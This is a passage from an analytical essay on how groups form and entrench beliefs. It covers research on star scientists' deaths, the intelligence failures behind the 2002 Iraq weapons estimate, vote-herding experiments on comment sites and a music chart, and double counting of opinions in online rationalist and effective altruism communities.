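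Azoulay and colleagues found an increase of about that size. Papers by scientists who had never published with the star rose by 8.6% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total changed little. Of every 100 papers otherwise expected, the collaborators' 11 became about nine and the outsiders' 89 became about 97. These figures exclude the star's own papers.

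The newcomers mostly worked on central questions in the field but used ideas from elsewhere. Their output grew more in papers that did not cite the star than in papers that did. The increase was largest among the most cited work, with newcomers' papers in the top 1% for citations up by about 38%. Greenberg's study is a reason not to equate citations with truth, but the result at least suggests that the newcomers weren't just publishing minor papers.

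### Whether the stars had kept rivals out

Only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that judge NIH grant proposals in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. Leaving these six out hardly changed the results, so it is unlikely that the results came from stars using official positions to block rivals. This is weaker evidence against informal influence, since a star can also advise an editor or write a harsh anonymous report on a rival's paper.

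Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to put people off. As evidence, they compared how much outsiders' work grew in different kinds of field. The percentages below are derived from their estimates.

| Feature of the star or field | Growth where it was below the median | Growth where it was above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to the star's work | 4% | 13% |
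| The star's NIH funding | 1% | 18% |
| Similarity of the field's papers to one another* | 22% | 7% |
| Collaborators' share of the field's NIH funding* | 19% | 9% |
| Editorials written by collaborators* | 16% | 9% |
| Collaborators on NIH panels* | 14% | −8% |

*Only fields of the more highly cited stars.

The more eminent the star, the more outsiders entered the field after the death. Fewer entered where the remaining researchers formed a compact group or the star's collaborators had more control over money and journals. This is some evidence of gatekeeping, though only by the star's allies after the death, and it is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Many of the differences in the table could be due to chance, the number of editorials is only a rough guide to who edited journals, and fields with powerful collaborators may differ in other ways.

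Fear of a powerful opponent is only one reason to stay away from a star's field. An outsider might reasonably expect someone with a large laboratory and decades of experience to solve the important problems first. She might also take the star's success as evidence that the established approach is right, which is informational influence. She could stay away for either reason without hiding an opinion, even if the star wasn't hostile.

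The death may also have freed money for newcomers, but this was probably not the main cause of the growth. NIH awards connected with the field did shift from collaborators to outsiders. However, there was less growth where the collaborators had held more of the funding, and one would expect more if money were the main cause.

Planck's account fits these findings less well. The newcomers were mostly established scientists from other fields, rather than a new generation replacing ageing opponents as he had imagined. The effect also came mainly from stars who died relatively young, and was small and uncertain for older ones. The new work generally did not overturn what the star had believed. By one measure of how far papers displace their predecessors, it added new ideas without making the older ones obsolete.

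It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the star's field replaced work they would have done in other fields. A dominant figure may help a young field by getting people to agree on methods and build on one another's results. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", but in the published version they call the effect on social welfare ambiguous and draw no policy conclusions.

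### Ignored evidence and missing evidence

In the myositis case, scientists ran experiments that could have corrected the accepted view, and journals published them, but most later papers left them out. Greenberg recovered this evidence by reading the literature systematically. In the stars' fields, some of the work that might have challenged accepted ideas did not exist while the star was alive, so no literature search could have found it. Azoulay and colleagues could estimate how much was missing only by comparing fields after hundreds of stars' deaths with similar fields where no star had died.

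The urn game and Weatherall and O'Connor's model differ in the same way. But missing work is harder to judge than ignored work, because we know what the six critical papers found but not whether outsiders would have discovered anything important if they had entered the stars' fields earlier.

Ignoring evidence could also keep new evidence from being gathered. If grant reviewers expect a proposal to build on the published consensus, a scientist with a rival theory of myositis needs the papers that challenge that consensus to show that her idea is plausible. When review articles leave those papers out, her idea looks unpromising both to her and to the people deciding whether to fund it. Neither study measured how often this happens, and the NIH did not give Greenberg any rejected proposals.

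## The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons

A doctor who doubted the claim about β-amyloid could have looked up the six critical papers, but people who rely on secret intelligence can rarely check the evidence themselves, so they depend on analysts to tell them how strong it is. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, found no significant stockpiles and no active programmes.

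Two American inquiries investigated what went wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on interviews with more than 200 people. President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. In 2005 it told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements, as the Arms Control Association reported. In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler published a third review in July 2004.

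### How the agencies reached their estimate

Analysts had underestimated Iraq before. In November 1990 they thought it was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had been much closer to having one. In 1995 Iraq admitted to a larger biological programme than the agencies had suspected. The agencies lost their best source of information when United Nations inspectors left in 1998. At the end of 2000 they still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps towards rebuilding its nuclear programme.

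In September 2002, as Congress prepared to debate war with Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the intelligence agencies' joint view. Such estimates typically take three to six months, but the agencies finished this one in under three weeks. They borrowed text from earlier papers, held one all-day meeting to settle differences, and skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official later told the Senate committee that outside experts would have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

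That was not quite true. Government analysts disagreed about one of the two main pieces of evidence, and some CIA officers distrusted the other.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets.

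The Energy Department, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought Iraq was probably telling the truth when it said the tubes were for rockets. A centrifuge made from these tubes would have worked badly, because they were too narrow and their walls were too thick. Iraq was also seeking enough of them for at least 100,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly developing a bomb had ever run. In August 2001 the department pointed out that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed.

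The CIA's analysts became more confident because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, called the tubes a poor choice for rockets. But the CIA was deferring to experts who had less evidence than it supposed. The center's two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket or how precisely rocket makers usually specify such tubes, and they later said that they had never received the Energy Department's paper.

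Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, and in early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications to check them against the tubes. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The dissenters were not silenced on this point, since Energy and State recorded their objections in the estimate and the CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed. Their objection failed to change the conclusion partly because every agency accepted that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and many analysts treated that as evidence of what Iraq intended. The Energy Department also weakened its own case by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, even though it rejected the tubes as evidence. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, the activities of former nuclear scientists, and reports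 that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without them? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department | No | No | Not shown |

If each row of this table had one vote, a majority would reject the tubes as evidence, a majority would find the other evidence too weak, and a majority would still conclude that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The real count was different because other agencies sided with the CIA, but the example shows how a joint conclusion can hide that its supporters reject one another's reasons. The estimate attributed the view to "most agencies" and gave the agency that knew most about centrifuges no more weight than any other.

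The Energy Department's position may not have been entirely sincere. Its analyst told the commission that the department had faced no political pressure but "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding. If the position was insincere, it was close to what Kuran and Sunstein call knowledge falsification, and it removed the most authoritative potential dissenter on the larger question.

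Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found that the evidence there matched the government's account of the tubes. The CIA replied that Iraq was deceiving the inspectors.

### Curveball

The claim about biological weapons rested mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. American intelligence called him Curveball. He described a fleet of mobile laboratories and said he had been present when an accident at one killed twelve people. German intelligence questioned him but wouldn't let the Americans do so. It sent his statements to a Pentagon intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check whether he was reliable.

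Doubts about him arose as early as May 2000, when an American official who met him noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that his trailers supposedly used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said.

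That autumn, a CIA division chief asked a German representative over lunch whether the Americans could see Curveball. By the chief's account, the representative called Curveball "crazy" and possibly a fabricator, but said his service would officially deny this. The chief passed on the warning without much urgency because he assumed the agency had other sources. He did not learn how much depended on Curveball until early 2003.

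On 19 December 2002, a senior CIA officer argued with one of the agency's weapons analysts about whether to trust Curveball, the Iraqi source who claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons labs. The analyst said that Curveball's account was detailed, technically sound and supported by another source. The officer replied that the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described. The meeting had been called by an assistant to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin. The assistant sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as the "master" of the case, and played down the objections in his written summary.

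The division chief said he later warned McLaughlin in person and mentioned the problem to the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the United Nations. McLaughlin remembered no such meeting, and Tenet said Curveball had not come up. The commission couldn't settle who was right, but found that the criticism became milder in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy. Powell had spent days trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech, but he was unaware of these doubts when he described the mobile laboratories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

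Unlike the dispute over the tubes, these objections appeared only in e-mails, internal messages and conversations. The estimate cited an Iraqi defector "deemed credible" who had described the laboratories, and reported that several sources supported the claim. The other sources had each supplied one report. The Pentagon service had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, which analysts began using again two months later.

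A hundred reports from one man are little more reliable than the man himself. If there is a 60% chance that he is honest and well informed, repeating his story doesn't raise it. But officials who read the President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles, often couldn't tell whether two articles came from the same source. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer was usually another article, which other readers could take for further evidence. Questions about a claim therefore made it look better supported, much as reviews had done for the myositis claim.

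### Building new judgements on old ones

The Senate committee used the word "layering" for building an assessment mainly on earlier assessments without carrying forward their uncertainties. Its main example was the claim that Iraq had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons and had made much of this in the past year. The claim about recent production depended on a chain of inferences:

1. Satellite pictures showed a particular kind of tanker truck at ammunition depots.
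2. Analysts took the truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons.
3. They inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons between depots.
4. They concluded that it had resumed production and added to its stockpile.

The committee accepted that analysts often have to reason this way, but it is dangerous to treat each "probably" as a "yes" at the next step. For example, if there is a 70% chance that the truck indicates such weapons, a 70% chance that those weapons are chemical ones on the move, and a 70% chance that such movements indicate new production, the whole chain has only a 34% chance of holding. An analyst who treats the first two steps as settled will report 70%.

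The first step was also weaker than it looked. The agencies had more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts didn't know how much it had grown. Some of the activity they took to be new may have gone unphotographed before. After the war, imagery specialists concluded that the trucks had probably been doing routine maintenance and supply work.

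Confidence about one kind of weapon also raised confidence about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports reversed that drift, because the analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Curveball influenced an assessment of weapons he had said little about, and the two conclusions then seemed to support each other.

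The belief also shaped what evidence the agencies looked for. According to the Senate committee, managers asked collectors to find Iraq's weapons, not to find out whether it had any. Several human sources said before the war that it had none, but officers tended to dismiss them as lying or uninformed. Sources who described weapons seemed more valuable to them. A stronger belief in the weapons made collectors more likely to send back reports that supported it, and those reports strengthened the belief further.

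### Janis's theory of groupthink

The committee blamed much of this on "group think". The psychologist Irving Janis had popularized the term in 1972 with a book about how able advisers had agreed to disastrous policies. His main cases were the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the failure to prepare for Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, the decision to advance into North Korea in 1950 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He later added the Watergate cover-up. He contrasted these with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, where he thought similar groups had decided well.

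Janis believed that the main condition for groupthink was cohesion, meaning that members like one another and value belonging to the group. Cohesion becomes dangerous when the group is also cut off from outside advice, has a leader who makes his preference known, lacks orderly methods for weighing options, has members with similar backgrounds, or is under severe stress. Members then start to care more about staying united than about judging the situation realistically.

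He listed eight symptoms. Members think the group is invulnerable and morally right. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and press dissenters to conform. Some act as "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information. Some of these symptoms resemble the pluralistic ignorance and false enforcement described earlier. The theory's distinctive claim about the cause is that friendly, close-knit groups are especially at risk.

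Experiments have given that claim little support. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers trained some leaders to encourage discussion and others to push their own view. Groups with open-minded leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but it made no difference whether the members already knew one another. In 1985, Carrie Leana also found that groups with directive leaders considered fewer options. Members of her less cohesive groups held back more information.

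Cohesion may have two opposing effects. People care more about the approval of friends, which fits Bond and Smith's finding that Asch's subjects conformed less to majorities they did not identify with. But they may also trust their friends to forgive an objection. In 1994, Brian Mullen and colleagues combined the experiments and found that cohesion did harm mainly in groups that also met some of Janis's other conditions, such as having a directive leader.

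Historical cases are harder to test, because people who know that a decision turned out badly tend to find faults in how the group made it. According to an essay on the website E-International Relations, groupthink theory suits retrospective studies of famous cases better than broad tests. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues had raters use historians' accounts and a standard set of statements to describe the groups in Janis's cases. The ratings mostly matched Janis's view of which groups had suffered from groupthink. Faults in leadership and procedure predicted the symptoms, but cohesion and outside threat did not. In 1998 Roderick Kramer used newly released records to argue that the decisions on Cuba and Vietnam owed more to presidents' political calculations than to a wish for harmony.

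So there is reasonable evidence that domineering leaders and poor procedures narrow discussion, but little that cohesion by itself makes groups decide badly.

### Does groupthink explain the Iraq estimate?

The Senate committee said that the agencies had shown four aspects of groupthink. They had considered few alternatives, gathered information selectively, discouraged criticism and rationalised collectively. They had not used the red teams or devil's advocates they kept for challenging assumptions. As an example of collective rationalisation, the committee cited contractors whom the CIA had hired to study the tubes. The contractors received information only from the CIA, consulted no other agency and finished in a day.

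In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2011) rejected the diagnosis of groupthink. Janis's theory is about small, cohesive groups that meet face to face, but the Iraq analysts worked in competing agencies and many of them barely knew one another. A former official described the CIA's tests of the tubes as "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline", which does not fit a group seeking harmony.

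Jervis is right about Janis's theory. The committee listed symptoms without showing that the supposed cause was present, and most of those symptoms have other explanations. Someone already confident will look for confirming evidence and explain away the rest even when working alone. Analysts can also share a mistake because they have read the same reports, just as Condorcet's jurors can make the same mistake without ever meeting.

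The diagnosis better fits the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, which was a single organisation. Some of its analysts told the commission that managers rewarded views that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. After the war, an analyst who had investigated Curveball in Iraq argued that Curveball was a fabricator. The analyst's office director accused him of "making waves", and the analyst said he was later asked to leave. A colleague who wanted to reassess the chemical weapons claims said he had to leave too. These events came too late to explain the estimate, though analysts may have sensed the same attitude before the war. The centre does not seem to have been unusual. In a 2004 survey, 17% of its analysts said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23% in the CIA's analytical branch as a whole.

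Jervis also argued that the analysts' inference was plausible. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden his programmes and obstructed inspectors at great cost to his country. It was hard to see why he would keep obstructing them if he had nothing left to hide. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that he had wanted to escape sanctions while still looking strong to his enemies. Few people would have believed that explanation in 2002. Jervis thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

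A simple calculation partly supports him. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq has a weapons programme, and thinks any one search would have a 90% chance of missing it. If a search finds nothing, she should lower her confidence only to 78%. Ten independent failures would lower it to 58%, but the failures would not be fully independent, because a government that can fool inspectors once can probably do so again. Iraq's past success at hiding weapons was therefore a good reason for analysts to change their minds slowly.

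Analysts sometimes treated the lack of evidence for Iraqi weapons programmes as proof of how well Iraq was hiding them, although a failed search can't make a programme more likely. They warned in the estimate that they were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, but did not add that the missing portion might not exist.

The inquiries and Jervis disagree less than their language suggests. The commission also thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had kept some weapons, but complained that the suspicion had become a presumption. The inquiries and Jervis still disagree mainly about how much better the agencies could have done. The agencies could have got the right answer about the tubes from facts already in government files. An honest account of Curveball would have left them with a suspicion about biological weapons and very little evidence.

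Defenders of the agencies often add that other countries' intelligence services also believed Iraq had such weapons, even where governments opposed the war. This is good evidence that the error did not come only from Washington, but weaker evidence that the inference was sound. The services exchanged reports, often without naming the source, so a service that heard Curveball's story from two allies could easily count it as two separate accounts.

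The Butler Review found similar problems in Britain. It concluded that an allied service's reports on Iraq's production of biological agents were seriously flawed. It also warned that worst-case estimates could become "prevailing wisdom" once their caveats were dropped. But the British had been more cautious than the Americans about the tubes, noting that no definite intelligence linked them to a nuclear programme. The British shared most of the Americans' assumptions about Saddam, so those assumptions did not make the American conclusion about the tubes inevitable.

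### Political pressure

When the analysts wrote the estimate, many of them already thought war was inevitable. Senior administration officials had already said publicly that Iraq had the weapons. Each inquiry examined whether this had changed the analysts' conclusions.

- The Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the agencies to exaggerate.
- The Silberman-Robb commission found that analysts had changed no judgement because of pressure, though the climate had made them too ready to accept dubious evidence.
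- The Butler Review found no deliberate distortion in the British assessments, but said that the government's public dossier had gone to the outer limits of the intelligence.

The American findings rest largely on what analysts said about themselves. Any who had changed their views to please the White House would have had good reason to deny it, and might not have noticed doing so. Asch's students, with much less at stake, underestimated how often they had yielded. Three Democratic members of the Senate committee, John Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, wrote separately that its report did not fully explain the intense pressure on the agencies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift from earlier assessments to the 2002 estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it.

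The timing gives some support to both sides. Curveball's reports began raising assessments of the biological threat in 2000, before Bush took office, and the CIA reached its view of the tubes in 2001. But the shift from saying that Iraq *could* have biological weapons to saying that it *has* them was not complete until the estimate. Jervis doubted that pressure was the main cause. He pointed out that the administration had pushed hardest for evidence of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and the CIA had largely resisted.

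Pressure can also work without changing anyone's opinion. An official responsible for the Middle East described a general "zeitgeist" to the commission, but said he didn't see how the analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the intelligence they had. Analysts knew that American troops might soon face these weapons, so they leaned towards the worst case without telling readers. Soldiers might die if the analysts wrongly dismissed the threat, which was worse than the embarrassment of a false alarm. The analysts had also just been through the inquiries into the attacks of 11 September 2001, which criticised the agencies for failing to connect scattered clues. Those who feared missing another threat had a reason to overstate this one even if no politician pressed them to.

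The inquiries also left out how policymakers used the intelligence. The president had not authorised the commission to investigate this, and the Senate committee put it off to a second phase. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) complained that without this information nobody could say whether the White House had pushed the agencies too little or too much. The blog Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* goes further and argues that the invasion cannot be blamed on an innocent intelligence failure. It cites a report that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole estimate at the time, and that the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it. If so, a more careful estimate might have changed the debate in Congress without changing the president's decision.

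## Online communities: votes, deference and evidence counted twice

Officials who read about Curveball in separate articles couldn't tell that the claims all came from one man. Someone who sees fifty votes under an online comment has a similar problem, because she doesn't know how many voters judged the comment for themselves and how many liked it because others already had. But researchers can investigate this on a website by casting a few votes of their own.

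### A false first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site whose members rate one another's comments up or down. They couldn't name the site for legal reasons, but it resembled Reddit. They followed 101,281 comments over five months. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, they randomly chose 4,049 comments to receive a false upvote and 1,942 to receive a false downvote. UPI (2013) reported that members viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times. That averages only about three ratings per comment, so one false vote could be a large part of the score a reader saw.

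The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched comment. The absolute change was small, since only about 3% of views led to any rating. But later readers did not correct this advantage, and it accumulated. Comments given a false upvote ended with scores 25% higher on average, and MIT News reported that they were 30% more likely to reach a very high score.

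False downvotes also attracted imitators, but even more people disagreed and voted the comment back up. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two reactions cancelled out in the final scores. So users corrected undeserved criticism but not undeserved praise.

Members of this site usually voted up, which may explain the difference. Where most votes are positive, an unfair downvote is easy to notice and a reader can cancel it with an upvote, while an undeserved upvote looks like all the others. Given this tendency, the sociologist Duncan Watts asked whether the result was specific to this site. Muchnik and colleagues also detected herding only in some subjects (politics, business, and culture and society) and not in others (economics, IT, general news and "fun").

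At least part of the false votes' effect seems to have come from changing members' opinions rather than changing who voted. Taylor reports little evidence that the false votes drew in a different sort of voter, while the same groups of members did change how often they voted up.

### When a downvote hides a comment

A similar experiment on Reddit found almost the opposite for comments. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) used a program to cast random votes on some of 93,019 posts and more than 96,000 comments between September 2013 and January 2014. They subtracted these votes before comparing the final scores.

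| | Effect of one false upvote on the average final score | Effect of one false downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site | +25% | No clear change |
| Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments | No clear change | −37% |

The most likely reason is that the two sites order comments differently. The unnamed site put the newest first, so readers still saw downvoted comments. Reddit ranks comments by votes and by default shows only the top 200. In a busy discussion, one early downvote can therefore hide a new comment from readers who might have upvoted it.

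There are two reasons to treat the 37% figure with some caution. Most Reddit comments never received a vote and a few received thousands, so a handful of popular comments can move the average a lot. The program was also supposed to choose upvotes, downvotes and no vote equally often, but the data contain 35,704 comments with a false upvote and only 28,952 with no false vote. That gap is too large to be chance, so the groups may have differed in some other way too. The three groups of posts were almost equal in size, so the smaller effects on posts are more trustworthy.

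Glenski and Weninger also cite a survey in which Reddit users said other people's votes had little influence on their own. Asch's students similarly underestimated how much they conformed.

### Eight versions of one music chart

These experiments show that an early vote matters, but not how far popularity can diverge from merit. Measuring that requires running the same history several times, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They invited 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers and young adults, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

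One fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero, and the researchers assigned people at random, so only chance and imitation could make the worlds differ.

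In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. Different songs also succeeded in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. A visitor who knew only one world would have seen strong agreement about which songs were good, and could not have known that the agreement was partly due to chance.

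The experiment had two stages, with about half the visitors in each. In the first stage the songs appeared in random positions, and in the second the worlds listed them in order of popularity. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second stage. The ordered list made the counts more noticeable, but it also put popular songs where people look first, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

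Position mattered because people tried few songs. The average visitor listened to fewer than four of the 48, and at least half listened to no more than one. Download counts could therefore influence which songs people heard as well as how much they liked them. People couldn't come to like a good song they never played, just as an unused treatment produces no results in Weatherall and O'Connor's model.

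In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity counts and let another 12,207 people choose among them. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the market as a whole did not stay reversed, partly because the very best songs recovered.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery could work. Some people resist the crowd and choose what is best, and their choices give others a reason to do the same. Suppose that one person in five always picks the better of two songs, while everyone else copies a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. If the better song starts with 10% of the choices, its share rises to 28%, 42% and 54% over the next three generations. But if the other four in five always pick whichever song is ahead, the better song's share rises to 20% and stays there. A chart that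 draws attention only to the leader may bring people closer to this second case.

### One piece of evidence, counted again and again

Most of the questions debated on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason more accurately, have correct answers, unlike the question of how good a song is. LessWrong also ranks contributions by votes, which it calls karma. In *Meta*, a member described the vote experiment and asked whether the forum should worry, since one would expect the bias to be worse where comments are sorted by popularity. Many members also take part in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Both communities have written a great deal about their members' habit of deferring to one another.

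One error that concerns them can occur even when nobody is afraid or trying to fit in. Suppose three members each think a charity's programme is as likely to work as not. Then a trial reports a result that is three times as likely if the programme works as if it doesn't.

1. Priya reads the trial. Her odds are now 3:1, or 75%, which is correct.
2. Omar reads the same trial and also reaches 3:1. He then notices that Priya agrees, counts her opinion as separate evidence worth another 3:1, and multiplies the two to get 9:1, or 90%.
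3. Lena counts the trial (3:1), Priya's opinion (3:1) and Omar's (9:1). She reaches 81:1, or almost 99%.

A fourth member who reasoned this way would reach 6,561:1. There is still only one trial, so all four should be at 3:1.

Few people would be this careless. But suppose each member gives earlier opinions only a fraction w of their full weight, by raising the odds to the power w before multiplying. The nth member then reaches odds of

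3^((1 + w)^(n − 1)) to 1

Setting w = 1 gives the figures above. With w = 0.1, meaning everyone discounts other opinions by nine tenths, the tenth member still reaches odds of about 13:1, or 93%. The weight w works like the reinforcement r in the toy calculation about the bridge committee, and a small value does little harm until many people have spoken.

Double counting makes a group harder to correct than an information cascade does. Followers in a cascade know they are copying and remain unsure, but Lena is almost certain. If new trials as strong as the first went against the programme, one would bring Priya back to even odds, but Lena would need four. A belief can therefore survive clear contrary evidence even where nobody would suffer for abandoning it.

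Other people's agreement still has some value. If Omar is afraid that he misread the trial, Priya's opinion should reassure him. Agranov's students seem to have used one another's guesses in this way. But such reassurance can only justify bringing Omar's odds back up to 3:1.

The calculation shows the effect of double counting, but not how often forum members do it. Some evidence from forecasting suggests that it isn't always the main problem. In 2014 Jonathan Baron and colleagues discussed why moving the average of many people's probability forecasts closer to 0 or 100% often makes it more accurate. If those forecasters had mostly been double counting, their average would probably have been too extreme already. People who read one another's opinions every day may behave differently.

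### Independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

Members of these forums have proposed that people keep track of two answers to each question. One is an independent impression, which is what someone would believe if she gave no weight to other people's opinions, though she may still use facts and arguments they have given her. The other is an all-things-considered belief, which also takes account of what others think and how reliable they are. The usual advice is to act on the all-things-considered belief but, when sharing a view, to say which of the two it is.

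Omar could say that his own reading of the trial gives 3:1, and that Priya's view makes him more confident. Lena would then know how much evidence his agreement adds. Giving both separately also lets people disagree modestly. A member can say that the evidence looks weak to her but that the experts are probably right, so the group hears her doubt even if she doesn't act on it. Some of Asch's independent students did much the same when they reported what they saw despite thinking the majority was right.

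Independent impressions may still rest on the same evidence. Suppose a newcomer multiplies the odds reported by all three members. If they report 3:1, 9:1 and 81:1, she gets 2,187:1. If they all report independent impressions of 3:1, she gets 27:1, which is much better but still nine times too high. To get the correct odds of 3:1, she also needs to know that they read the same trial.

Members may also find it hard to tell what they would think without other people's opinions. Someone who learned about a subject on the forum saw the forum's favourite arguments first and may never have seen the best arguments against them. People also forget why they believe things, so a borrowed view can come to feel like their own. Similarly, an employee may reasonably carry out her manager's plan without being convinced by it, because organisations need people to act together. But if she repeats the plan's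 assumptions often enough, she may start to believe them, and her colleagues may count her as another person who has thought the matter through.

These are members' own observations about how they think. The nearest experimental support is Deutsch and Gerard's finding that students made far fewer errors if they wrote down their own answers before seeing anyone else's. But those students were judging the lengths of lines, and they had formed their answers before the group could influence them.

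### Enthusiasm and departing moderates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, described two other ways in which a group can become too sure of itself. In one, which he called an affective death spiral, people's liking for an idea feeds on itself. It starts from the halo effect, the tendency to assume that something good in one way is good in others. Someone who admires a theory of economics easily believes that it also explains history. That belief makes her admire the theory more, so she more readily believes that it explains marriage too.

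How far this process goes depends on how many new compliments each compliment produces. If each leads to an average of 0.9 more, one compliment produces about ten in total before the process dies out. With an average of 1.1, the process can keep growing until something else stops it. A group can raise the average because members hear one another's compliments as well as their own, and may treat a critic as disloyal.

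In Yudkowsky's other account, the members with the most doubts are the most likely to leave when a group suffers a setback, such as a failed prediction. He compared this to evaporation, which cools a liquid because the fastest molecules escape. Suppose five members put the chance that their doctrine is true at 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%, an average of 67%. Bad news lowers each estimate by ten points, and the two least confident members leave. The other three are now at 60%, 80% and 85%, so the group's average has risen to 75% even though every member has become less confident.

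The departures may then also change the minds of the members who stay. The moderates raised most of the objections, and without them the others hear mostly agreement. The member at 60% used to be in the middle of the group and is now its main doubter, so she may leave next.

Psychologists have tested the halo effect many times, but the spiral as a whole is an extrapolation from it. The account of departing moderates is partly arithmetic, since an average must rise when its lowest figures drop out. It also needs evidence that doubters are the ones who leave and that those who stay then become more extreme. Yudkowsky argued from examples and the analogy with evaporation. A proper test would follow the same people before and after they left, because a survey of current members can't show whether members changed their minds or the doubters left.

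### Should members trust one another more than outsiders?

If a community's views partly reflect who joined and who stayed, its members have less reason to trust those views. *Ingroup Deference*, an essay by an economist in the effective altruism movement, begins with a strong version of this argument. It holds that sharing a goal doesn't make effective altruists better informed, so on disputed questions they should give one another's judgement no more weight than anyone else's. Otherwise they risk becoming an echo chamber, like the environmentalists who convinced one another that nuclear power is more dangerous than most experts believe.

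Members often reply that outsiders haven't studied the arguments. The essay argues that this reply isn't enough on its own, using a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Roughly, if two people start with the same assumptions, and each knows that the other reasons perfectly, they can't go on disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge between them. The less informed person would realise that the other knew more and would change her mind. So when outsiders hear that a well-informed group disagrees with them and don't change their minds, this is some evidence against the group. Sikh scholars probably know the arguments for Sikhism better than anybody, but they should still treat it as some evidence against Sikhism that most people find it too implausible to investigate.

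The economist nevertheless concludes that the strong version goes too far, because members sometimes know how an unusual belief arose. In a simplified version of the essay's example, half of all people initially give a claim a 33% chance of being true, and the other half give it 50%. A researcher then investigates, with a 10% chance of finding evidence that should raise anyone's estimate by 17 points, a 10% chance of finding evidence that should lower it by the same amount, and an 80% chance of learning nothing. Afterwards she reports an estimate of 50%.

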